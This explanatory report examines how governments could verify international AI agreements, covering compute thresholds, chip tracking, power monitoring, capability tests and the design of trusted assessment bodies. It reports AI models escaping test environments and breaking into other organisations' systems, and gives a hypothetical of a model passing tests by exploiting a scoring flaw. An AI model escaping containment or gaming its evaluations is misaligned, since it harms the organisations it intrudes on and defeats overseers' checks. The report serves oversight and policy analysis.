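In a letter on 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to oversee advanced AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, were among the signatories. The letter followed several cases in which AI models escaped from poorly isolated test environments and broke into other organisations' computers.

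The proposed body would set standards for containment, the measures that keep a model from reaching outside systems during development and testing. It would also keep a register of serious security incidents and eventually make it public. The scientists want developers to keep the most advanced models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. They argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. The month before, six American companies had signed an accord with the White House, but the accord has no formal means of enforcement.

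Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and not signs of a threat to humanity. The letter's supporters could accept much of that. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes the letter as calling some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". If carelessness caused them, shared standards might prevent many of them, whatever one thinks about the more distant dangers. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, thinks the bloc's existing AI law is sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, but it does not bind the American or Chinese governments.

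Unlike the existing panels, the body would set rules and collect reports as well as assess evidence. Its register would depend on developers reporting their own failures, and experience with the ozone treaty has shown how much self-reporting can miss. One advantage over that treaty is that organisations could also report when an AI agent had broken into their systems. The register would still miss agents that escaped unnoticed and break-ins that the system's owner chose not to report.

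## What an AI agreement would need scientists to settle

Suppose governments agreed that nobody may carry out an AI training run above 10^26 FLOP without notifying the other parties. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and 10^26 is a hundred trillion trillion. President Biden used the same figure in a 2023 order, since revoked, that required American companies to report their largest training runs.

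Inspectors can't weigh a training run as they would check plutonium against the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg, so experts would have to agree on how to estimate the run's size from outside. They would also have to say how long a computing threshold would stay useful, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing.

### Three million chip-days

Developers train large models on thousands of specialised chips working together. Assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, manages during training. To reach the limit, one chip would need

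10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds ≈ 2.9 million days

A cluster of 100,000 chips would take 29 days, and one of 10,000 chips about 290 days.

This calculation uses the speed the chip achieves in practice. If its theoretical maximum is 10^15 FLOP a second, the developer is using 40 per cent of it. Inspectors who knew the number of chips and the dates of the run would still have to estimate that share. A developer that claimed to use only 30 per cent would report 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP for the same 29 days and would not have to notify anyone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this estimate among the unsolved research problems in verification.

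The rule would also have to define a training run. Developers usually train a model in stages, starting with a long one called pre-training, followed by shorter ones to improve particular skills. They may also use one model to write training material for another. A definition that covered only pre-training would leave out later computing that makes the model more capable, but one that covered everything would be hard to apply, because someone else may have trained the model that wrote the material.

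A developer might also divide one large training run into several smaller ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this with bank customers who split a payment to stay below a reporting limit. Banks can look for this pattern because the payments pass through them, but a company that trains on its own chips has no such intermediary.

Specialists also disagree on where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Only four set a threshold, and they would ban training above levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

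| Training compute | Proposals that would ban training above it | Chips needed to reach it in 29 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | One | 1,000 | 1 megawatt |
| 10^25 FLOP | One | 10,000 | 10 megawatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | None | 100,000 | 100 megawatts |
| 10^27 FLOP | Two | 1 million | 1,000 megawatts |

The thousandfold difference reflects different views about which models are dangerous, and the arithmetic cannot show which view is right. The choice between them largely determines what inspectors have to look for, from one of the largest industrial sites in the world at the top of the range to a building that uses about as much power as a large hospital at the bottom.

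### What inspectors could learn

| Evidence | What it could reveal | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | The largest run a country could carry out | What the chips are doing |
| Power use | Which sites do a lot of computing | Whether they are training a model or running one for customers |
| Inspections | Whether the declared chips are where they should be | Sites that nobody declared |
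| Workload records | What each chip did and for how long | Whether the records are true |

Counting chips is feasible because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow new chips from these factories to data centres.

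Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, but only 15 per cent of the total to particular facilities. They think further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. At the speed assumed above, a million chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in three days.

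As with the material unaccounted for at a plutonium plant, there are enough of these chips to hide a violation, though most of them are probably doing ordinary work for owners who never published anything about it. An inventory of 20.2 million chips would have to be accurate to about 0.5 per cent to rule out a secret cluster of 100,000. Epoch AI used public sources, so governments that required declarations should get a much more accurate count.

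Power use can help inspectors find sites missing from the inventory. The 29-day run would consume about 70 gigawatt-hours of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat is visible from above. In one test, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images recognised every facility above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the 10-megawatt figure rests on this single analysis and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and a government that tried hard to hide a larger one might succeed.

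A site's electricity use does not show whether it is training AI models or doing other heavy computing. Cryptocurrency mines also draw power day and night, and US officials have identified 137 of them in the country.

Inspections need the least preparation of the methods for checking known sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that inspectors could start immediately if governments let them in. They would count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none were removed. They would learn little about places they had no reason to visit, as was the case in Iraq before 1991.

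Inspectors would need workload records to find out what the declared chips were doing. They could then rule out a large secret run by checking how much chip time is unaccounted for, a method called compute accounting. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days in a year, and a run of 10^26 FLOP uses 2.9 million of them, or 8 per cent. If the operator can prove what the chips did for more than 92 per cent of those chip-days, too few remain for a secret run of that size.

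Inspectors could test the records by repeating a sample of the work. Suppose that 8 per cent of the records are false, that each covers the same amount of computing, and that repeating the work always exposes a false one. Checking 36 records at random would then catch the operator with a probability of

1 − 0.92^36 ≈ 95 per cent

Two of these assumptions are optimistic. The same program can give slightly different results when run twice, so a mismatch does not prove fraud. Researchers also don't yet have reliable tests for records designed to survive a partial check. Repeating the work would also expose the company's code and data unless it happened on computers that both sides trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

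Researchers are working on ways around this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, so that others could later compare the record with what the operator declared. The method covers only clusters that inspectors know about. Scher and Thiergart also favour restricting the connections between groups of chips. These connections could carry enough data for a group to answer users' questions but far too little for it to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would then need to check the cables but not the code.

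### Why the threshold would age

A limit on computing is only a stand-in for a limit on what models can do, and the relation between the two changes as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor r each year, then after t years a model that once took 10^26 FLOP takes

10^26 / r^t

If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it falls 9-fold in two years at r = 3 and 36-fold at r = 6. Published estimates of r cover a much wider range than 3 to 6.

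| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the figure comes from | Compute needed after two years | Chips needed for a 29-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bottom of Ho and colleagues' range | 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 |
| 2-fold | Bottom of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 25,000 |
| 3-fold | Illustration | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 11,000 |
| 6-fold | Top of the Safety Report's range and Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 2,800 |
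| 50-fold | Top of Ho and colleagues' range | 4 × 10^22 FLOP | 40 |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* took its range of 2-fold to 6-fold from a 2024 study. The wider range comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They assume that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F:

C = k log(F) + b

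The constant k says how much capability rises with extra computing, and b stands for the quality of the training methods. To estimate k, they compared larger and smaller models that Meta had trained in the same way. They then attributed the remaining improvement in the best models to better methods. On average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell each year by a factor of

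exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The equation has the same form as the one for an explosion's magnitude, and its constants, too, may differ from one developer to another. Ho and colleagues had data for only three families of models, all from Meta. One family gives a factor of 4, another 5 and the third 20, and Ho and colleagues do not know why the third is so different. Other companies train their models differently, and many do not publish how much compute they used.

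The answer may also depend on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examines an earlier estimate that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient over ten years, a factor of about 2.7 each year. For very small models, the ten-year gain could be as little as 20-fold, or a factor of 1.35 each year. One design change, the switch to the transformer network used in today's language models, produced most of the measured gain. If progress comes in such jumps, a treaty that lowered its limit by the same percentage every year would be too strict for a while and then suddenly too lax.

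No international body has settled the question. The AI panels summarise published estimates, and none is responsible for maintaining a threshold. The most direct experiment would be to train models with old and new methods at several sizes and compare them, but each training run at the size in our rule would take 2.9 million chip-days. Companies presumably know a good deal from their own trials but have commercial reasons not to publish it.

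Even with a perfect estimate, governments would have to decide the purpose of the limit. If they feared a particular ability, such as helping to design a pathogen, they would have to lower the limit as developers needed less compute to produce that ability. If they mainly wanted notice of the most advanced models, they might have to raise it. The compute used for the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, so a growing number of routine projects would exceed a fixed limit, and the notices would become less useful for identifying the most advanced models.

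Lowering the limit would make violations harder to find. On the 6-fold estimate, the cluster needed for the 29-day run would shrink below 10,000 chips, the smallest size satellites can reliably spot, in less than 16 months. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail as the limit falls. Tracking new chips and monitoring known data centres remain more effective, though they cost more as the number of sites grows.

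Faster hardware creates a similar problem for an agreement to stop training altogether. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two rival countries that pause their most advanced work while the supply of computing keeps growing. The longer the pause lasts, the less time a secret programme needs to reach the level at which both countries stopped, and the less time the other side has to respond. The IAEA can keep the same detection deadline for plutonium, but an AI inspectorate would have to shorten its deadline repeatedly. The model is theoretical, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than any date it gives.

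### Rules on what a model can do

Governments could avoid the ageing threshold by limiting a model's abilities directly, however much computing went into it. They would then need an agreed way to measure ability. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 test results from 179 models to place models and tests on one scale. If a model has capability C, a test has difficulty D, and α describes how sharply scores rise with capability, then

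expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

On a scale that measures both model capability and test difficulty, a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should get half the questions right. Scientists can use the scale to compare models that never took the same test, which would help a treaty body replace tests that had become too easy.

The scale is less precise than a legal limit would require. Ho and colleagues related it to the "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model completes at a given success rate. A difference of 0.2 on their scale, about the gap between the best model and the tenth best at the time, corresponds to

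exp(3.69 × 0.2) ≈ 2.1

times the time horizon. A small error in the score could thus turn a four-hour model into an eight-hour one. A single number also hides differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a programming test and worse on one that involved images.

The same team tried to detect sudden acceleration in AI progress, which might well count as a warning under a treaty. In simulations where progress doubled in speed, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. But when the pace had not changed, it raised a false alarm 38 per cent of the time on average. The IAEA's advisers recommended a false alarm rate of no more than 5 per cent for nuclear inspectors. Ho and colleagues therefore suggest using their method to decide what to investigate, not as proof.

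Test scores also depend on the instructions a model gets, the software around it and how much computing it may use to answer, as the AI institutes found in their joint tests. Testers also need a rule for cheating. If a model passes 60 of 100 programming tasks, but passes 15 of those 60 by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of solving the problem, testers have to decide whether those 15 count.

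| How testers treat the 15 tasks | Score |
|---|---|
| As passes | 60 per cent |
| As failures | 45 per cent |
| Leave them out | 45 of 85, or 53 per cent |

If the treaty's limit were 50 per cent, the model would break it under two of these conventions and comply under the third. There are reasons to use each one. The model did not solve the 15 problems, so counting them as passes would overstate its programming ability. But it might have solved them if it had tried, and governments also worry about models that can find flaws in other people's software. Testers cannot choose between the conventions without knowing what the limit is meant to prevent.

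*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI verification with nuclear arms control, where inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check against objective standards. Under a 1987 treaty, for example, inspectors had to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Neutron detectors could distinguish them because the missiles carried different numbers of warheads. Researchers can examine the inside of an AI model too, but they have no method whose results the whole field would accept as conclusive.

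Inspectors would also have to confirm they were testing the right model, because a country could submit a weak one and use a stronger one. Scher and Thiergart suggest running both the test and the everyday work inside protected areas of a chip, which can confirm which model is running without revealing the model itself. They doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a well-funded government.

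### What is ready and what is not

Four studies have assessed how governments could verify AI agreements. Scher and Thiergart wrote one for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Harack and colleagues' report came from Oxford, and Baker and colleagues' report came from a team led by RAND, an American research organisation. Chinese and Western researchers jointly wrote the most recent study, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026).

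| Study | Available now | Needs research | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Inspections, interviews, programmes for whistleblowers | Most other methods | Years, though one monitoring device might take less than two |
| Harack and colleagues, July 2025 | Checks on agreements to pool resources and, within political limits, to share knowledge or chips | Checks on rules for computing in data centres | Up to five years of serious effort |
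| Baker and colleagues, July 2025 | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Security features in chips, devices that monitor chips from outside | Depends on progress with a list of technical problems |
| Shih and colleagues, November 2026 | Varies between methods | Further testing of methods that both countries could accept | Depends on further research and talks with officials and industry |

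The studies broadly agree that people can begin verification work before the equipment is ready. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which should be able to expose a violation by itself. The first consists of security features inside the chip that record what it does. Two more use outside devices, one to intercept data passing between chips and the other to measure quantities such as power. The remaining three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If each layer missed a violation half the time and their errors were independent, all six would miss it together only 1.6 per cent of the time. With only the three layers that depend on people, the figure would be 12.5 per cent. Nobody has measured the real rates, and all three of those layers could miss the same well-kept secret.

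Harack and colleagues give the most specific timeline, estimating five years for data-centre rules. They based this estimate on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that training methods improve rapidly and that training is spread efficiently across many small data centres. Their system would need monitoring hardware in the data centres and a shared facility, checked by both sides, that could analyse secret data without revealing it.

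The four studies are not fully independent. Aaron Scher also contributed to the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage worked on both the Oxford report and Baker's. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and published before formal peer review. All four are paper studies rather than tests, so their estimates are closer to those the Geneva experts made in July 1958 than to the results of the seismologists' later trials. The shortest estimate, less than two years for a device attached to existing chips, is close to the optimists' view in the UN's 2025 brief.

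Engineers have begun to work on the problem together. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Their topics included power sensors and repeating a developer's computations.

### Twenty-four tools from the IAEA

Another approach is to start with methods that inspectors already use. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to evaluate countries' nuclear programmes. The paper considers how hard each equivalent would be to build, whether it would need international cooperation, who would want it and how soon it could work.

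Of the three tools she discusses in detail, the most feasible is a database of public information. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day, and analysts check the entries for the countries they follow. Independent researchers could build one for AI without permission from any government or company. Voluntary reporting is the second most feasible, because AI companies already publish some information about their models but could stop at any time.

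The third tool, a complete list of the material at each plant, got a low rating. For AI, it would be a confidential list of the chips and other equipment in each data centre. Counting chips is not difficult, but no international organisation has the power to demand the list. For the rule in our example, the list would be the most useful of the three tools, since the other two would reveal an unannounced run only if someone had written about it or chose to report it. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, but they suggest that the main obstacle to such a list is legal rather than technical.

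### Reporting how companies use their chips

A rule that covers only large training runs would miss much of the research that makes its threshold outdated, because researchers test new training methods in many small experiments. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing between uses such as developing better AI, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would check the reports, ideally with government support.

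Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, wants to slow AI development and has only medium confidence in the proposal. He argues that if a rule delays large training runs but not research, better methods accumulate unused, and capability could jump suddenly when training resumes. A cap on research computing, such as his example of 10 per cent of a company's total, would reduce that risk.

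Auditors would first have to agree on what belongs in each category. An experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably might count as safety research or as product development. If a company reported 10 per cent but had put another 5 per cent in the wrong category, its real research share would be 15 per cent, one and a half times the cap. Countries use the IPCC's guidelines to solve the same kind of problem when they assign emissions to sources, but nobody has written such guidelines for AI computing. The auditors would also have to check for chips that the company had left out of its report, so the proposal depends on a reliable chip inventory.

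### The case for doubt

Sceptics have good reasons to think that AI will be harder to verify than nuclear material. A finished model is a file that can be copied, whereas a kilogram of plutonium can only be in one place. Someone who steals a copy can run it without a large training run, so a rule requiring notice of such runs would not reveal it, and seizing the original would not remove the copies.

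Supporters of compute rules accept this and focus on the chips. Harack and colleagues point out that AI cannot run without computing hardware. Their argument is strongest for training, which needs many chips for weeks. It is weaker for running a copied model, which takes far fewer chips, and weaker still if ordinary consumer chips become good enough to run one.

Secrecy is another obstacle. The evidence needed to settle a dispute includes a company's code, training data and model, and in a military data centre it might include state secrets. Information barriers like those for warheads could partly solve this, but an AI inspector would have to answer more complicated questions than whether an object contains plutonium. Baker and colleagues also warn that a badly designed verification system could leak sensitive information or concentrate power in the hands of whoever ran it.

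The speed of change may be the hardest objection to answer. Over five years of preparation, the compute needed to train today's 10^26-FLOP model would fall 243-fold if methods improved threefold a year, and about 7,800-fold at the sixfold rate. The 29-day run would then take about 410 chips in the first case and 13 in the second. By the time a system designed around today's largest data centres was ready, the chips needed to reproduce the capability that prompted it could fit in an office. The system could still monitor the largest models of that time, which may matter most, but it would no longer prevent what governments had originally feared.

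Scientists could narrow some of these uncertainties before any treaty exists. For example, a data centre operator could run a set of known tasks while teams from several countries tried to estimate the size of each training run from power readings and records. Their errors would give negotiators a first estimate of the detection threshold and the false alarm rate. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and deliberate attempts to defeat the equipment. IFP, an American think tank, wants Washington to use its new AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The dialogue had no verification mechanism when it was announced in September 2026, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

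## When governments trust an assessment body

Several countries could run a trial together to measure the error rates of AI monitoring, but rival governments would still have to believe the figures. Political scientists have studied for decades why governments act on some expert findings and ignore others. Much of their evidence comes from environmental policy, so applying it to weapons requires some care.

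### Relevant, credible and legitimate

Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, argue that an assessment influences people only if they find it relevant, credible and legitimate. A government finds an assessment relevant ("salient" in the book) if it bears on a decision the government has to make, credible if the evidence and methods seem sound, and legitimate if the process was fair and took account of the government's concerns.

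Each government makes these judgements for itself, so the same report can persuade one government but not another. The UN's AI panel had not yet published anything when the United States voted against it, so the United States was disputing the panel's legitimacy, not the credibility of its findings. One of the book's case studies asks why global assessments of climate change and biodiversity had much less influence in India than in developed countries. Velasco and colleagues note that early bodies such as UNSCEAR had little input from developing countries, which is one reason a government might doubt that a sound report was fair.

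Improving an assessment in one respect can harm it in another. For example, a panel that gives more seats to government nominees may look fairer but lose some of its best scientists. Clark and colleagues came to think that an assessment needs a minimum level of each of the three qualities to have influence, and that even reaching those levels does not guarantee influence.

The researchers reached this view through two rounds of case studies. In the first, they asked why some environmental assessments had changed policy while others had little effect. In almost every case, the long process of arguing and learning around the report mattered more than the published report itself. They had expected the answer to lie mainly in what the reports said and in the links between the scientists and the users. In the second round, they returned to their cases to examine how that process affected what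 each audience thought of the assessment.

The studies did not all reach the same conclusion. Liliana Andonova compared Polish and Bulgarian responses to assessments commissioned by the European Union and the World Bank, and attributed the differences to how the assessments had been carried out. Stacy VanDeveer studied acid rain assessments in Central and Eastern Europe and found that they gained influence largely because the politics around them, rather than the assessments themselves, had changed.

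Cash and colleagues had made the same three-part claim in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). They drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a study of volcano warnings. A related paper by Cash, Clark and Alcock covers American water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasts and North Atlantic fisheries.

The evidence is wide-ranging, but Clark and colleagues describe their work as exploring propositions rather than testing hypotheses. They also acknowledge that scholars of international relations are sceptical, because governments tend to assume that others put out information to gain an advantage. This suspicion is likely to be stronger in arms control than in water management, because a government that trusts bad data about a rival's nuclear tests may lose a military advantage, which would probably matter more to it than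 a harvest lost to a bad rainfall forecast.

### Experts who shape what states want

The other main idea is that experts can change what governments want. Peter Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, called such experts an epistemic community, meaning a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim.

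In Haas's account, officials who face a problem they do not understand turn to experts. The experts explain its causes and the likely effects of various policies, and the officials use this to work out their country's interests. If officials in several countries hear the same explanation, their governments' aims may converge. Experts who take posts in ministries and international organisations can keep their influence long afterwards, as many of the Geneva seismologists could after joining the test-ban organisation.

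Experts need shared policy aims as well as shared scientific knowledge to form an epistemic community. Hans Bethe and Edward Teller came to agree on the physics of muffled nuclear explosions, but Bethe supported a test ban and Teller opposed it.

Haas's method for detecting such influence is laborious. Researchers have to identify the network's members and use early publications, testimony and interviews to establish what those members believed. They then trace what the members did and ask what the government would probably have done without them. A strong study also compares countries where the network was active with countries where it was not, and policy before the network became active with policy afterward.

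The special issue examined five such communities and two similar groups, in fields that included ozone, whaling and banking regulation. The study closest to treaty verification, *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992), concluded that an American community had played a key role in spreading the idea of nuclear arms control internationally. That community was made up of several factions, united partly by opposition to intellectual and political rivals, so experts may not need to agree on everything to have an effect.

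Haas did not claim that experts can override power. One contributor, G. John Ikenberry, studied the economic settlement after the Second World War and found that experts could agree only on matters removed from the main political struggle. Cross (2013) adds in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most later research focused narrowly on scientists and single cases. A single case can show that experts were present when a government changed its mind, but much less easily that they caused the change.

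### Six conditions, eight cases

Neither theory explains how a treaty negotiator should set up an assessment body. The history of verification suggests six conditions that are more concrete and might help rival governments trust one. The table rates eight cases against these conditions. It omits the AI panels because there is not yet an agreement for them to support.

| Case | Rivals' own experts take part | Raw data open to all parties | Fact-finding kept apart from compliance judgement | Narrow mandate | Methods tried before they bind | Errors corrected in public | What followed |
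|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva experts, 1958 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No network, and a 1963 treaty that left underground tests legal |
| Geneva seismologists, 1976–1996 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A working network, but a treaty not in force |
| IAEA safeguards advisers | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Regular inspections, which missed Iraq's secret programme |
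| IPCC inventory task force | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Reports that outsiders can check, without penalties under the Paris Agreement |
| Ozone panels | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | An end to most CFC-11 production, but no explanation for HFC-23 |
| OPCW science board | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Destruction of declared weapons, but sarin attacks in Syria |
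| VEREX | Yes | Not applicable | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not applicable | No verification after the United States rejected the protocol |
| Warhead dismantlement experts | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Not applicable | No treaty to verify |

Some of the "partly" entries are debatable. The 1958 experts did not judge anyone's compliance, but their choice of a five-kiloton standard was partly political. The Americans published corrections that the Soviet side long refused to discuss. Scientists publish their measurements of ozone-depleting gases in the air, but factory records are not as open. Some governments have no nationals among the advisers to the IAEA or the OPCW.

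Rivals' experts took part in both the successes and the failures. The 1958 conference included both sides of the Cold War, and VEREX was open to every member of its treaty. A government whose own experts took part cannot easily call the findings foreign propaganda, but it can still reject what diplomats do with them.

Successful and failed bodies also both had narrow mandates. VEREX's may have been too narrow, since it ruled out proposing a verification system. The seismologists had a narrow subject too, but they had to specify a network, so negotiators had a design they could adopt.

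Every body in the table at least partly separated fact-finding from judging compliance, so these cases cannot show what happens without that separation. The closest example is the five-kiloton standard, which caused a revised estimate of the network's performance to lead to a dispute over the terms of the deal.

Nuclear inspections suggest that governments can accept a verification system without open data. Countries let the IAEA keep inspection results confidential partly because they want their own industrial secrets protected. They may have less reason to tolerate this confidentiality when they suspect the agency itself, as Iran does, because outsiders cannot examine the full inspection record.

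The case for trying methods first rests mainly on the two attempts to design a seismic network. Both dealt with the same subject and involved the same main rivals, but only the later group ran trials, which exposed faults while no government was accused of anything. The comparison is far from a controlled experiment, because instruments improved enormously and the Cold War ended between the two attempts. Air measurements also worked as a way to catch illegal CFC-11 producers, although nobody had run a trial of them for that purpose. However, scientists had used the instruments for research for years, which gave them much of the experience a trial would have provided.

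Public correction of errors is the factor that best matches the outcomes. Four of the five bodies that served a working system fully did this, and none of the three failures did. But the causation may run the other way, because a body has to survive for some time before it can build a record of correcting itself. VEREX finished in 18 months, and warhead experts have never run a system whose mistakes could come to light.

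### How much control over the text?

Of the conditions for trust, separating facts from politics causes the most trouble in practice, because governments want a say in what experts write. The best evidence of what happens when they get one comes from the IPCC. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared drafts of eight summaries with the versions that governments approved.

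All eight grew, by between 17 and 53 per cent. Mach and colleagues studied the one on climate impacts most closely and counted 886 changes. The scientists made 598 of them before the approval meeting, after reading governments' written comments, mostly to improve clarity, rigour or explanation. The 288 changes made at the meeting had more to do with policy relevance and adding examples.

These figures do not support the charge that governments gut the science. However, the team itself classified the purpose of each change, and one member, Christopher Field, had belonged to the IPCC's leadership. The count also misses some kinds of political pressure. De Pryck, who based *Governmental Approval* partly on her observation of IPCC meetings, writes that authors sometimes censor themselves to avoid a government's red lines. Such a change would be counted as the scientists' own. The count also misses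 proposals that fail at the meeting, because they appear in neither draft. According to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, Finland wanted a more recent summary to call fossil fuels the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line was not included.

The passages that were cut reveal more than the total length does. In the 2014 summary on reducing emissions, the section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233, and the graphs of emissions by country income group were removed. That year's synthesis report lost a box on the climate convention's central objective.

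A finding in basic physics fared better, even though it also had political implications. It concerned the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide the world can emit before warming reaches a given level. *Changing climate change* recounts that China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to cumulative emissions in 2013, and that this was reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved. The passage still grew from 145 words to 275. The scientists had expected resistance and prepared support for every sentence.

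Scientists have some bargaining power too. De Pryck describes how governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice, but its authors threatened to resign. The delegates did not want to lose them, and the two sides reached agreement the next day.

Verification mostly produces findings about what particular countries have done, which is the kind of finding that governments cut. If reports needed approval by consensus, an accused government could delete the evidence against itself. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2025, when members of the ozone treaty dropped the mention of eastern China from a request to their scientists.

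Approval may not secure much commitment from governments. After governments approved the IPCC's 2018 report on warming of 1.5°C, the United States stated for the record that approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement" of all the findings. At that year's climate conference, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the report. Still, the disclaimer suggests that the United States thought approval carried some weight.

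The best compromise is for governments to approve the methods in advance and let experts publish the results without their permission. The test-ban organisation works this way. Governments settled the monitoring network and data-handling rules in the treaty, and the Vienna centre can report an event without the consent of the country where it occurred. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposed a related division for AI, with a UN report that governments would help to write over several years and a separate annual report, led by independent scientists, on advanced systems.

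Advance approval also has a weakness, because governments can often foresee whose violations a method will reveal. They can then block the method instead of the finding, or refuse to let experts work on it, as they did with the IPCC's volume on removing carbon from seawater. Early trials reduce this problem somewhat, since it is easier to agree on how to count something before anyone knows whose count will be too high.

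### Were the governments willing anyway?

Governments may find verification good enough when they already want a treaty and find fault with it when they do not. Every entry in the table is consistent with this explanation. If it is right, assessment bodies are getting credit for the effects of political will.

By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor explosions down to the threshold the US government had demanded in 1963, but governments did not adopt a comprehensive test ban until 1996. In *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees*, Andresen, Baral and colleagues (2018) reviewed environmental agreements on subjects from whaling to acid rain and concluded that the design of a scientific committee can matter but is "seldom decisive". Agreements tended to achieve little where political conflict was strong, even if the scientists agreed.

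Governments can also use doubts about verification as a pretext. *The politics of verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) examined the American–Soviet talks of 1982 to 1990 on how to verify two treaties limiting nuclear explosions, and found that they showed how people can misuse technical arguments to promote a political agenda. If an objection is a pretext, better instruments will not remove it, because the government raising it can always find another.

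Political will can differ within a government, which the sceptic overlooks. *The Politics of Verification* (Gallagher, 2003) traces the test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton and finds divisions inside states as well as between them. Coalitions formed slowly, and the assumptions about verification that dominated American policy made stable agreements harder to reach. In a divided government, technical evidence can matter without converting committed opponents if it persuades enough of the undecided, or gives supporters an answer when opponents say that the other side will cheat.

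Governments have sometimes changed their positions after new technical work. In 1962, better earthquake counts led the United States to cut the number of inspections it demanded by at least half. This concession on the central issue of the talks was not enough to produce a treaty. Van der Vink and Paine report that the talks of the 1980s produced new procedures and also changed attitudes towards Soviet compliance. Soviet politics changed a great deal in the same years, so verification explains only part of the change in attitudes.

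The first test-ban talks also show that willingness is not enough. Both governments had stopped testing by late 1958, a sacrifice that showed their interest, but faulty estimates still helped undo the agreement. In 1994, by contrast, negotiators could draw on more than 17 years of work by the seismologists, and they finished the treaty in under three years.

Political will and sound methods therefore both seem necessary, at least for a treaty that depends on detecting hidden activity. Assessment bodies still have a role, but a smaller one than their admirers sometimes claim. They can make a willing government's promise easier to check and leave a reluctant one with fewer excuses. They have not been able to make nine governments ratify the test-ban treaty, or get the members of the ozone treaty to explain where the missing HFC-23 comes from.

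### What eight cases cannot settle

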